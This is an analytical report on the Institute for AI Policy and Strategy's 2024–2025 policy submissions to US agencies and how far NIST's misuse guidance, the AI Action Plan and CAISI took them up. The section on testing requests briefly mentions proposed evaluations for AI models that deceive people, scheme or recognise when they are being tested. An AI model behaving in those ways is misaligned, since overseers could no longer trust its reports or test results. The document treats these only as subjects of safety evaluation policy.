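# The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's submissions to the US government, 2024–2025, and how far they were adopted

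## What IAPS submitted and how to tell whether advice was adopted

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is a US think tank that works on artificial intelligence and national security. In 2024 and 2025 it sent written advice to several parts of the US government, each time in response to a public request. The best known of these requests came from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which sought ideas for an AI Action Plan, a document recommending policy actions for federal agencies. The White House published the Plan in July 2025, four months after IAPS filed its submission, so readers can compare the two texts. Similarities between them do not show that IAPS influenced the Plan, because thousands of other people and organisations also responded to the request.

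### The institute

IAPS describes itself as nonpartisan. Its fiscal sponsor, the California think tank Rethink Priorities, runs its operations, and IAPS answers to Rethink Priorities' board. IAPS says that all its funding comes from philanthropic organisations and individual donors, and none from for-profit organisations. One funder is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that counts risks from advanced AI among its focus areas and is now called Coefficient Giving, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Open Philanthropy's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy General Support* records a recommended grant of $2,916,898, and its *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy General Support (April 2024)* (2024) records another of $828,049, for a total of about $3.7 million. The funding policy therefore excludes money from AI companies but allows it from donors with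 a strong interest in AI risk.

IAPS's *Shaping America's AI Future* lists nine contributors to the filing on the Action Plan: Onni Aarne, Asher Brass, Chris Covino, Shaun Ee, Amanda El-Dakhakhni, Erich Grunewald, Jam Kraprayoon, Joe O'Brien and Peter Wildeford.

### How a request for comment works

A request for information (RFI), or request for comment, is a notice in which a federal agency invites the public to send written advice by a deadline. The National Science Foundation published the notice for the Action Plan, *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), on OSTP's behalf on February 6, 2025. Each person or institution could send one response of up to 15 pages by March 15. Every response had to include a statement letting the government reuse its contents in the Plan "without attribution". The government promised only to consider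 the comments.

When an agency proposes a binding rule, the Administrative Procedure Act requires it to consider the comments it receives, and courts expect the final rule to answer the significant ones. OSTP was gathering advice for a plan, so it did not have to reply to anyone or explain why it took up one idea and dropped another. The public can read the submissions and the plan, but has to infer most of how OSTP used the advice.

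NITRD, the federal coordination office that collected the comments, lists 10,068 responses on its official page, *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, after removing duplicates and irrelevant submissions. OSTP published them on April 24, 2025, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. Reading them all in the 130 days between the deadline and the Plan's release would have meant reading about 77 a day.

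Agencies tend to consider comments as a group. The Defense Department also asked for advice on AI in 2024, and IAPS replied. The department's *AI and the DIB Roadmap* lists "insights" from that request as one input, along with an analysis of industry trends and a scan of work already under way. Advice can also appear in a document other than the one it was submitted for. Mondaq reported that OSTP planned to consider the Action Plan comments again when it wrote a separate strategy for federal AI research.

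### The submissions

Six IAPS submissions from these two years are public. IAPS did not date its web posts about four of them, so the approximate dates below come from the government's requests and other groups' replies.

- February 2, 2024, to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards and measurement agency. Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2024), in *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, urged NIST to recommend that developers give outside testers enough access, independence, expertise and resources. They also wanted it to sort out the different meanings of "red-teaming", which broadly means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.
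- Around July 2024, to the Department of Defense. The Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Base Adoption of Artificial Intelligence for Defense Applications* (2024) came out on May 22, and the legal alert *DOD Seeks Public Comment to Aid Its Adoption of AI* (2024) gives July 22 as the deadline. IAPS's *Response to the DOD RFI on Defense Industrial Base Adoption* proposed one department-wide team to set and oversee testing standards for the large general-purpose models that the military acquires through its contractors.
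- Around September 2024, to the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), then a part of NIST. IAPS's response to the institute's request dealt with NIST AI 800-1, draft voluntary guidance for developers on the risk that people deliberately misuse their models. The institute had released the draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), in July. Another research group, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), dated its reply September 9, in MIRI's *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024).
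- Around October 2024, to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. In September BIS had proposed a rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), under which companies would report on their largest models and computing clusters. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* asked for a voluntary channel for company staff and third parties, and for extra reports between the quarterly ones.
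- March 14, 2025, to OSTP. IAPS's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) runs to 14 pages under three goals: building trust in American AI, denying foreign adversaries advanced computing technology, and keeping up with changing capabilities.
- Around June 2025, to Senators Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds, and so to Congress and not to an agency. IAPS's *Response to the American Science Acceleration Project RFI* concerned the use of AI in scientific research. The date is a guess from ITIF's *Comments to Senators Heinrich and Rounds Regarding the American Science Acceleration Project* (2025), which another think tank sent on June 29.

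IAPS lists the last five submissions on its website. The list includes no comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that reported in July 2024 on open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download). But the list also omits the February 2024 filing, so the missing entry is only weak evidence that IAPS never wrote to NTIA.

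The administration changed partway through the period this list covers. NIST's (2023) request on red-teaming carried out an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. President Trump revoked that order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. It is therefore fairest to judge each 2024 comment by the document that the agency went on to write, and to use the Action Plan only for the March 2025 filing.

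### The AI Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) came out on July 23 under the names of Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP; David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser. Its three pillars are accelerating AI innovation, building American AI infrastructure, and leading in international AI diplomacy and security. They contain 30 headings in total. Each heading has a short argument followed by bullet points titled "Recommended Policy Actions", many of which name the agency that should take the lead. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, counts more than 90 actions in its analysis, *President Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025).

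The verbs in these bullet points differ a good deal in strength. In the plain-text copy in the AGORA policy database, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), one item is to "mandate" that agencies give suitable employees access to advanced language models. Another is for NIST to "consider developing" a guideline for detecting deepfakes, and a third is to "explore" a programme to sequence the genomes of life on federal lands. All three are recommended actions, but an agency could satisfy the third just by writing a memo.

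None of them has legal force of its own. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the Plan does not formally bind agencies or companies, and another firm, Lowenstein Sandler, calls it "not self-executing", meaning that nothing happens until an agency acts. Trump signed three executive orders on the same day that do bind agencies. They cover data-centre permits, exports of American AI and political bias in models the government buys. A recommendation that an order repeats therefore has stronger legal backing than one that appears only in the Plan.

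The Plan provides no new funding either. Only Congress can appropriate funds, and AEI's *The AI Action Plan* (2025) calls the document an executive-led strategy with "minimal reliance on Congress". Steidler, in *Five Things to Know from Today's White House AI Action Plan*, found no calls for large appropriations. Where the Plan mentions spending, it often relies on money and powers that agencies already have. For instance, under the item on retraining workers who lose their jobs to AI, the Department of Labor is to use "available discretionary funding". If a request needs a new budget, Congress would still have to appropriate the money, even if the Plan warmly endorses the request.

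### Judging adoption in four steps

A single recommendation often contains several requests, so each request should be checked separately. IAPS's last recommendation to the Defense Department, to draw on the expertise of US AISI, included three suggestions. The department should put AISI officials on the testing team, notify AISI when tests turn up particular threats, and include AISI in discussions about whether to disclose software flaws. The department could do one and ignore the others. Requests should also be separated from the reasons for them, because a government document may raise the same concern as IAPS, such as the theft of models, without recommending anything IAPS asked for.

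How finely to split a submission into recommendations is a matter of judgement, and it changes the totals. Splitting one adopted request into five adds four to the number adopted. A percentage of "adopted" recommendations therefore means little without the list of what was counted.

Next, rate each request against the government's text on a scale of four. Suppose that a think tank had asked the Department of Transportation to test the AI systems that schedule freight trains every year, and to publish the results. (Both the request and the replies in the table are invented.)

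| Rating | Meaning | What the government text might say |
|---|---|---|
| Match | The same action on the same subject, whatever the wording | The department will test rail-scheduling AI each year and publish the results |
| Partial match | The same aim, with a weaker verb, a narrower scope or a part missing | The department will explore ways to test rail-scheduling AI |
| Absent | Nothing on the request | The text covers self-driving trucks and never mentions rail scheduling |
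| Contrary | The opposite of the request | The department will stop testing such systems and leave the matter to the railways |

A "partial match" rating needs a note on what is missing, because some gaps matter more than others. If the text gives the job to a different agency, the change may be trivial or may defeat the purpose, depending on whether that agency has the staff and powers to do it. An idea rated "absent" was not necessarily rejected. The drafters may have disliked it, never noticed it, or thought that an existing programme covered it. For example, many responses to OSTP, including Google's, stressed immigration as a source of AI talent. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, notes that the Plan does not mention the subject. CSET attributes the omission to divisions among the president's supporters, which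 is plausible, but the Plan gives no reason.

The next step is to check who else wanted the same thing and whether the government already meant to do it. Most claims of influence are hard to support at this step. On the BIS rule, for example, IAPS and MIRI both asked for reports outside the quarterly schedule, MIRI in its *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024). Had BIS agreed, neither group could have claimed the change for itself. When NIST revised its misuse guidance, the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed several changes "aligned with our earlier feedback". "Aligned" is accurate, since others had commented on the same draft and may have prompted the changes.

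The government's own intentions are harder to rule out as an explanation. The Plan recommends that agencies consider a state's AI rules when they award AI-related funding. CSET points out that this matches what several large companies had asked for in their comments and resembles a moratorium on state AI laws that had recently failed in Congress. The comments may have prompted the recommendation, or the drafters may already have been trying to limit state AI laws. The drafters also had material other than the comments. Hyperdimensional's *America's AI Action Plan*, posted on the day of the release, describes months of research, writing and collaboration across the federal government.

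IAPS also tailored its submissions to their readers. In February 2024 it told NIST that it "works to understand and manage risks from frontier AI systems" (the most capable ones). In March 2025 it told the Trump White House that its research "enhances national competitiveness and mitigates emerging risks", and said its advice would serve the president's policy of "global AI dominance". This makes matches between its advice and government policy more likely, because advice that starts from the government's stated goals will often reach similar conclusions, even if no official reads it.

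Short of a drafter's own account, the best evidence that IAPS influenced a government text would be a specific mechanism in it that IAPS had proposed, that few or no other commenters mentioned, and that no earlier government document contained. We can learn almost nothing from whether the text credits IAPS, because every respondent had agreed that their comments could be reused without attribution.

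The last step is to check implementation, meaning what agencies or Congress did after the text came out. The evidence for this is rules, contracts, budgets, published standards and new offices with staff. According to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, Kratsios expected agencies to carry out the Plan's policies within six to twelve months. That period ends in July 2026. A recommendation's rating may differ from its outcome, because an agency may not act on one that matches the Plan perfectly, and Congress may enact one that the Plan never mentioned.

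## The 2024 comments on misuse and on open-weight models

IAPS's comments on NIST AI 800-1 are a good first case for the four-step method because US AISI published a revised draft about four months after IAPS submitted them. The revision fully meets one request, that developers measure what a model can do with access to tools, though the first draft already contained part of that idea. US AISI made partial changes on most of the other points, but did not adopt IAPS's proposal for a separate objective on responding to misuse. Open-weight models offer much less to compare, since IAPS's March 2025 filing did not ask the government to restrict or promote them.

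### The two drafts

The U.S. AI Safety Institute wrote the July 2024 draft mainly for companies that build "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten public safety, for instance by making it much easier for a non-expert to design a biological weapon. The guidance did not cover bias, factual errors or accidents. US AISI divided its seven objectives into 21 practices, each with detailed recommendations.

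| Objective in the first draft | What developers should do | Title in the second draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Anticipate potential misuse risk | List who might misuse the model and how; estimate its capabilities before building it | Identify potential misuse risk |
| 2. Establish plans for managing misuse risk | Decide how much risk is unacceptable; plan security and safeguards | Plan to manage misuse risk |
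| 3. Manage the risks of model theft | Stop outsiders and disloyal staff from copying the model | Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary) |
| 4. Measure misuse risk | Test for dangerous capabilities; have red teams attack the safeguards | Measure misuse risk associated with model deployments |
| 5. Ensure that misuse risk is managed before deploying foundation models | Release the model only if the remaining risk is acceptable | Mitigate misuse risk before deployments |
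| 6. Collect and respond to information about misuse after deployment | Watch for misuse, handle incidents, protect people who report problems | Monitor and respond to misuse |
| 7. Provide appropriate transparency about misuse risk | Publish regular reports; share reports of incidents | Disclose misuse risk management practices |

Under US AISI's advice, a company planning a model that might help criminals break into computer networks would first write a "threat profile" setting out who the criminals are, which of the model's capabilities they would need and what harm they could do. It would estimate those capabilities from similar models, decide how much risk to accept, and check whether its security could keep thieves from copying the model. If not, the company should "adjust or halt further development" until its security was good enough. Once the model was built, the company would test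 it, have a red team try to get round the safeguards, and release it only if the remaining risk was below its limit. After release it would watch for misuse and publish what it found.

US AISI released the second draft on January 15, 2025. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society had sent feedback on the first. NIST's list of key updates has five items:

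- an appendix on ways to evaluate models;
- appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse;
- more emphasis on "marginal risk", the risk that a model adds to what people could already do without it;
- better coverage of open models;
- advice for other companies in the supply chain, such as cloud providers.

Only the first item overlaps much with IAPS's six recommendations. US AISI also made a large change that is not among the six. In July it had told developers to define a risk threshold for each threat profile, but in January it told them to match safeguards to the model's expected capabilities and consider the result in light of their own risk tolerance.

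### Testing a model together with its tools

A language model on its own mostly produces text. It can do much more with a web browser, a way to run code, and "scaffolding", which is software that lets it work through a task in many steps. Testing the bare model may therefore understate what a criminal could do with it. IAPS called such additions "affordances" and wanted capabilities assessed both with and without them. It named two passages, which are best treated as separate requests: Practice 1.3, on estimating a model's capabilities before building it, and Practice 4.1, on measuring them afterwards.

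Practice 4.1 already covered some of this in July, when the U.S. AI Safety Institute advised developers to assess what an attacker could achieve with the model's weights and the "ability to integrate it with other tools". In January it recommended testing a model "during training, after training, and when integrated into a downstream system or interface". It also told developers to get the best performance they could out of the model, through means such as adjusting prompts and "software scaffolding".

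The new appendices go further. The appendix on evaluation distinguishes tests in which a model only answers questions from those in which it can also use tools, such as bioinformatics software. US AISI added that tests with tools may better indicate how a model performs under realistic conditions. In the appendix on cyber misuse, it suggested giving the model the tools a human expert would use, such as a debugger. Evaluators could then read transcripts of the model's attempts to see which other tools it had tried to use, and install those too. This report counts the request on measurement as a match.

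US AISI did not adopt the request on forecasts. It moved the passage on forecasts to the front of Objective 1 and expanded it from four recommendations to seven, but none of the seven mentions tools or scaffolding. This could matter because developers use the forecast to plan their security and safeguards. If they forecast only what the model alone can do, they may plan too little of both.

The match on measurement is weak evidence of influence. US AISI had the basic idea before IAPS commented. The explicit advice on scaffolding is new, but it could have come from other sources cited in the second draft's endnotes. These include guidelines from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, on getting a model to perform at its best; work by Google researchers on finding software flaws with AI; and US AISI's own tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models in late 2024.

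### Lifecycle, response and monitoring

IAPS's first recommendation was to rearrange the seven objectives to follow a model's lifecycle, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident. The U.S. AI Safety Institute reworded the objectives' titles but kept their order. It also added a circular diagram that matches the objectives to lifecycle stages, with a note that planning, protection and disclosure may apply at every stage. The diagram partly matches what IAPS recommended.

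Other commenters made similar requests. SIIA, a software industry association, wanted risk management to "span the entire lifecycle of AI systems". The Center for AI Policy counted the added detail on the lifecycle among the changes that aligned with its own feedback.

IAPS also proposed splitting Objective 6 in two, to separate responding to misuse from collecting information about it. US AISI kept both in one objective, perhaps because the first draft already had one practice for monitoring and another for responding.

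The split was meant to make room for more guidance on how to respond, and the January draft partly matches that request. The practice on responding has four recommendations in both drafts, but one of them became narrower. US AISI's examples of a response changed from "restricting access to the model or strengthening safeguards" in July to "strengthening safeguards or implementing new ones" in January. Restricting access still appears in an appendix of example measures, which include withdrawing a model altogether. The cyber appendix has some new advice, for instance on updating misuse detection quickly as attackers change their methods.

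In both drafts, the endnote to the recommendation on planning responses cites *Deployment Corrections*, an IAPS paper on handling incidents with frontier models. Its first author, O'Brien, later contributed to the March 2025 filing. The citation is the clearest sign that US AISI's staff knew IAPS's work. But it was already in the July draft, before IAPS commented, so it isn't evidence that the comments had any effect.

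IAPS's public summary gives the aims of its last three recommendations, on theft, red-teaming, and monitoring and transparency, but no specific changes. The ratings for these three therefore cover only the aims.

The second draft expands the guidance on monitoring and transparency in several places. US AISI added advice that developers track incidents together with cloud providers, outside researchers and law enforcement, address concerns from the public as well as from staff, and publish the results of tests they run after release. However, it dropped a recommendation that the people who receive information about a developer's risk management be independent of the developer and able to disclose its failings publicly. Without that safeguard, the draft only partly matches IAPS's request for more guidance on transparency.

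Several commenters wrote about monitoring. In *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation, part of the think tank ITIF, asked for a mechanism to report misuse after deployment. Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024), most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, wanted more on monitoring AI agents.

### Theft and red-teaming

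The section on theft became more specific but shrank from 13 recommendations to nine. The U.S. AI Safety Institute now referred developers to named NIST security standards and suggested two-party control, under which no one can access the weights alone. It kept the advice to halt development if the risk of theft was too high. The words "if necessary" in the new title make sense for open-weight models, since anyone can download their weights. These changes partly match IAPS's request for more detailed guidance.

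The second draft is also a partial match on red-teaming. It still has nine recommendations on the subject. One extends the first draft by advising developers to consider testing the model without safeguards, with safeguards, and as part of a finished product. Another is weaker, because in July US AISI had told developers to rely on outside experts who were "meaningfully independent from the model developer", while in January it listed independence as one of several factors to consider when choosing a team.

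That second change moved the text away from advice IAPS had given in February 2024. In that filing, IAPS (2024) had asked NIST to support independent outside testing and to provide guidance on threat modelling and "adversary simulation", which means imitating a determined and well-funded attacker. The July draft contained all of this in substance. It starts with threat profiles, and developers are to compare their red team's expertise, resources and time with those of a real attacker. On these points, the February requests were met more fully than those in the September comments, although threat modelling is routine in cybersecurity and US AISI hardly needed IAPS to suggest it.

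The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, wrote that "NIST adopted many of our recommendations". The Alliance may be right, but NIST credited no commenter by name in its announcement.

### What became of the guidance

NIST does not appear to have issued a final version. The second comment period ran until March 15, 2025. By then, President Trump had revoked the executive order that US AISI had cited as one of its grounds for writing the guidance. The draft also cited the National AI Initiative Act, so the revocation did not by itself end the project.

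There is little evidence of the draft's status in 2026. Werner (2024), *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*, a company blog post, described it as "still an active and current initiative as of August 14, 2025" in a note added in March 2026, seven months after that date. At most, IAPS's comments here changed a draft whose guidance, including its advice on tools, is voluntary for developers.

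NIST has continued the series with other subjects. In March 2026 it published AI 800-4, on monitoring AI systems after deployment (NIST, 2026). The report called best practices in the field "nascent" and gave checking that systems work reliably and tracking unforeseen outputs as its first reasons for monitoring. IAPS had wanted more guidance on the narrower subject of monitoring for deliberate misuse. The report shows that NIST is still interested in what happens after release, but it is not a finished version of the guidance IAPS commented on.

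### Open-weight models

Much of the monitoring and response IAPS wanted works only while the developer controls the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot see most of what they do with them and cannot take the model back. The U.S. AI Safety Institute made this point in its first draft. In the second, it suggested that developers consider offering a model through an API, which lets customers use the model without getting a copy, before releasing the weights. It also suggested working with the websites that host open models to deal with versions designed for misuse.

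*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, which NTIA published in July 2024, considered whether the government should restrict such models. It concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions at the time, but it did not rule them out later. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew. US AISI's second draft cites this report in its explanation of marginal risk.

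No IAPS comment to NTIA has been found, and endnotes 56 to 286 of NTIA's report do not cite one. No position in that consultation can therefore be attributed to IAPS.

A year later the White House was more enthusiastic about open models. In the Action Plan it let developers decide whether to release a model's weights, but said the government should create a supportive environment for open models. It said start-ups could build on them without depending on one supplier, organisations with sensitive data could run them on their own machines, and academics needed them for research. It also saw a strategic benefit if American open models became global standards.

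The recommended actions include better access to computing power for start-ups and academics. NTIA is also to bring interested parties together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. The actions under this heading do not include monitoring the risks of these models, which NTIA recommended in 2024.

The passage is not rated against the March 2025 filing because IAPS made no request there that the passage could match or contradict. IAPS may have left the subject out because it was content with the government's approach, had no agreed view, or preferred to use its 14 pages for other subjects.

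## Security standards and a federal centre for testing AI

The Action Plan matches IAPS's March 2025 filing most closely on testing AI models. IAPS wanted a federal centre within NIST for this, and the White House gave most of the functions IAPS had proposed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). IAPS can claim little credit, because the Commerce Department had turned US AISI into CAISI seven weeks before the Plan came out, and leading AI companies had also wanted such a body. On security, the White House shared most of IAPS's aims but usually chose narrower measures.

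### Security requests

The requests below come from the first goal of IAPS's filing, and the quotations come from AGORA's copy of the Plan.

| What IAPS asked for | What the White House recommended | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| NIST standards for protecting model weights at levels SL4 and SL5, and for protecting algorithms and training data | "Create new technical standards for high-security AI data centers" | Partial match: only for military and intelligence use |
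| A critical infrastructure sector for AI and advanced computing, under the Department of Homeland Security | No such designation | Absent |
| A pilot programme for sharing cyber-threat information with AI developers | "Establish an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center" | Partial match: for critical infrastructure in general |
| Classified threat briefings for developers | "Collaborate with leading American AI developers" to protect their innovations | Partial match: no mention of classified information |
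| Tracking of AI vulnerabilities in updated databases or through a new process | Sharing of known flaws through "existing cyber vulnerability sharing mechanisms" | Partial match: no change to the databases |
| NIST standards for secure and reliable AI | An assurance standard for intelligence agencies, and NIST-led work on standards in fields such as healthcare | Partial match: no general standard |
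| Priority for research on AI security and reliability | "Prioritize fundamental advancements in AI interpretability, control, and robustness" | Match |
| Support and funding for the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics computing power and data | "Build the foundations for a lean and sustainable NAIRR operations capability" | Partial match: no funding |

The first request in the table concerns the theft of model weights. IAPS warned that a hostile state could acquire advanced capabilities this way at a fraction of the cost of developing them. RAND, a research organisation, grades the protection of weights from SL1 to SL5, according to the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop. SL4 should stop the standard operations of leading state hacking groups, and SL5 should stop even the most capable states' top-priority operations. IAPS also asked for research into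 the technology both levels require, which suggests that it didn't expect companies to reach them with existing tools.

The White House wanted data centres that can resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", which is close to RAND's description of SL5. It also suggested involving federally funded research centres, several of which RAND runs. But the standards are for data centres that handle military and intelligence work, so they would not cover a company's best unreleased model if it were kept in an ordinary commercial data centre. The Plan recommends only that agencies "collaborate" with commercial developers, which they could do without sharing any secrets.

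IAPS wanted AI developers, cloud companies and chip manufacturers to form a new critical infrastructure sector, with Homeland Security in the lead. The US government recognises 16 such sectors, among them energy and water, and gives each a lead agency that helps its companies manage risks. The Plan's information sharing and analysis center is a much smaller undertaking. It would serve the existing sectors as a body through which organisations warn one another about threats. It might warn a water company that someone had tampered with the training data of a model that controls its pumps, but it would not make Homeland Security responsible for helping the company that built the model. The two proposals are easy to confuse because both put Homeland Security in charge and mention critical infrastructure.

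The body in the Plan is closer to IAPS's proposed pilot programme. IAPS's models for the pilot included CRISP, a Department of Energy programme in which electricity companies share data from their networks and receive analysis informed by government intelligence. An AI information-sharing centre could work the same way if AI developers were among its members.

Congress has moved closer to IAPS's position on vulnerabilities than the White House did. Two public databases, the CVE list and NIST's National Vulnerability Database, record known software flaws. IAPS wanted better coverage of flaws specific to AI. In June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill under which NIST would set up a voluntary programme to track such flaws, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee also voted 29–0 for a bill to write into law the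 National AI Research Resource, which has been a pilot since 2024.

The request on research is a match because IAPS and the White House wanted similar priorities in the government's next strategic plan for AI research. The White House also recommended a programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on interpretability (understanding why a model produces a particular output), control, and robustness against hostile inputs. It did not list two of IAPS's five priority areas, hardware security and the behaviour of AI agents that interact with one another. The match is poor evidence of influence, since the strategic plan is the obvious place to propose research priorities.

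### Testing requests

IAPS made most of its requests on testing under its third goal, but it proposed a centre and a point of contact under its first.

| What IAPS asked for | What the White House recommended | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| An AI Center of Excellence within NIST | A role for CAISI in 16 different actions | Match |
| One main point of contact for voluntary testing | No agency named as the contact, though CAISI leads evaluations with developers | Partial match |
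| Evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, by agreement with developers | "Evaluate frontier AI systems for national security risks in partnership with frontier AI developers" | Match |
| Classified evaluations by the National Security Agency (NSA), the National Nuclear Security Administration and others | Collaboration with "other agencies with relevant expertise in CBRNE and cyber risks" | Partial match: no mention of classified tests or of either agency |
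| Intelligence assessments of adversaries' AI, with reports to the White House and Congress | "Prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects" | Partial match: no reports to Congress |
| Evaluation standards for deception, collusion between AI agents, and automated AI research | Evaluations of cyber, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosives risks | Absent |
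| Guidance on independent testing, with legal protection for good-faith researchers | An "AI hackathon initiative" for academics | Partial match: no guidance or protection |
| A rapid-response council on sudden AI threats (REACT) | Changes to existing incident-response plans | Absent |
| Continuation of the TRAINS taskforce | No mention | Absent |

The missing standards on deception and automated research matter because they concern the risks least like those the government already knew how to test for. IAPS wanted NIST to measure whether models deceive people, scheme, or understand their own situation (for instance, that they are being tested), and how far they can do AI research themselves. In the Plan's introduction, the White House promised to monitor "emerging and unforeseen risks", which could include all of these, but none of the recommended actions addresses them. The Commerce Department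 had already given CAISI a narrower focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).

The Rapid Emerging Assessment Council for Threats (REACT) would have brought together experts from government, industry and universities at short notice. If a new model unexpectedly proved able to disable power grids, for example, the council could have met before anyone used it that way. The White House instead recommended that agencies add AI to the procedures they follow after a cyber incident. Those procedures would help agencies respond to an attack on the grid, but they do not set up a group to assess the model beforehand.

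The Plan omits the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) taskforce, perhaps because the administration saw no need to include an existing group. CAISI was still convening it in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The taskforce's members, experts from several agencies, regularly give feedback on CAISI's evaluations. IAPS got what it wanted here, so the outcome differs from the rating.

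### The Center of Excellence and CAISI

US AISI's future was uncertain when IAPS filed its advice. IAPS wrote that the government could restructure, re-house or replace the institute, as long as there was a "center of gravity" for its functions. Almost any outcome other than closing US AISI without a successor would have met this request.

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that US AISI would become CAISI and stay within NIST. He complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and said the new centre would help innovators. The table compares IAPS's proposed functions with those in his department's statement and in the Plan.

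| Function | IAPS's proposal | CAISI's role | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Advance the science of evaluating AI | Develop evaluation methods with other agencies | Kept |
| Testing | Evaluate models with their developers | Make voluntary agreements and lead unclassified evaluations | Kept, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" |
| Standards | Write standards for security and reliability | Write security guidelines and help industry with voluntary standards | Kept for security; the June statement omits reliability |
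| Help for other agencies | Share expertise, including with agencies that oversee particular industries | Coordinate with security agencies; under the Plan, also publish evaluation guidelines for all agencies and hold meetings twice a year | Kept |
| Work abroad | Engage with other countries' AI institutes | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments | Cooperation dropped, advocacy added |
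| Foreign AI | None for the centre; a task for the Director of National Intelligence | Assess adversaries' systems for backdoors and foreign influence; under the Plan, also test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points | Added |

CAISI therefore has most of the functions of IAPS's centre under a different name. The Plan's "AI Centers of Excellence" share the name of IAPS's centre, but they would be places around the country where companies and researchers could try out AI tools with the support of regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration. They are closer to IAPS's separate proposal for "hubs" in particular industries, which would run pilot programmes and remove regulatory barriers.

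In a national security memorandum of October 2024, President Biden made US AISI the government's primary point of contact with AI developers for voluntary testing. He also told the NSA to prepare classified cyber tests and the Energy Department, mainly through its nuclear security agency, to test for nuclear and radiological risks. Much of IAPS's advice on testing amounted to keeping these arrangements, whatever the new administration called them. The filing asked for a "primary federal government point of contact" with AI developers, to facilitate voluntary testing. Less than three months later, the Department of Commerce called CAISI "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" for testing. This phrase may not reflect IAPS's influence, because Biden's memorandum had already described US AISI's role in very similar words.

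Other respondents also wanted the government to keep such a body. In its response to OSTP, OpenAI proposed a reworked US AISI as AI companies' single point of contact with the government. Anthropic asked the White House to preserve the institute and build on its testing agreements. Both companies had signed such agreements in August 2024, and a voluntary testing centre can do little without companies like them, so their views probably counted for more than a think tank's. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a post for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie described CAISI as a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". He thought this reflected support from lawmakers of both parties, industry groups and the public. IAPS's filing was at most one of several influences on the outcome.

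### CAISI's record to late 2026

CAISI has done much of the testing that IAPS wanted. It renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On May 5, 2026, it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST said that developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that evaluators can see what a model can do when it does not refuse. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, which goes beyond the "unclassified evaluations" in CAISI's original remit and is closer to what IAPS requested.

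The NSA gained a larger role in June 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director sets the standards and decides which models meet them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before their first release to "trusted partners". The order goes much further than the Plan on classified cyber testing, but IAPS had wanted the NIST centre to lead evaluations and the NSA to develop the cyber tests. The Federation objected that nobody outside the government checks the NSA's decisions, and proposed that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors.

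The government now discloses less about its AI testing than it used to. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the White House had completed a voluntary framework for such tests. The White House had not released the text when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Congress began asking the same month why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story from November.

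The centre still makes some of its work on methods public. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes Scale AI's test of chemistry risks, released in October. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra ability people gain from using AI. These documents can help other evaluators, but they do not replace results on particular models.

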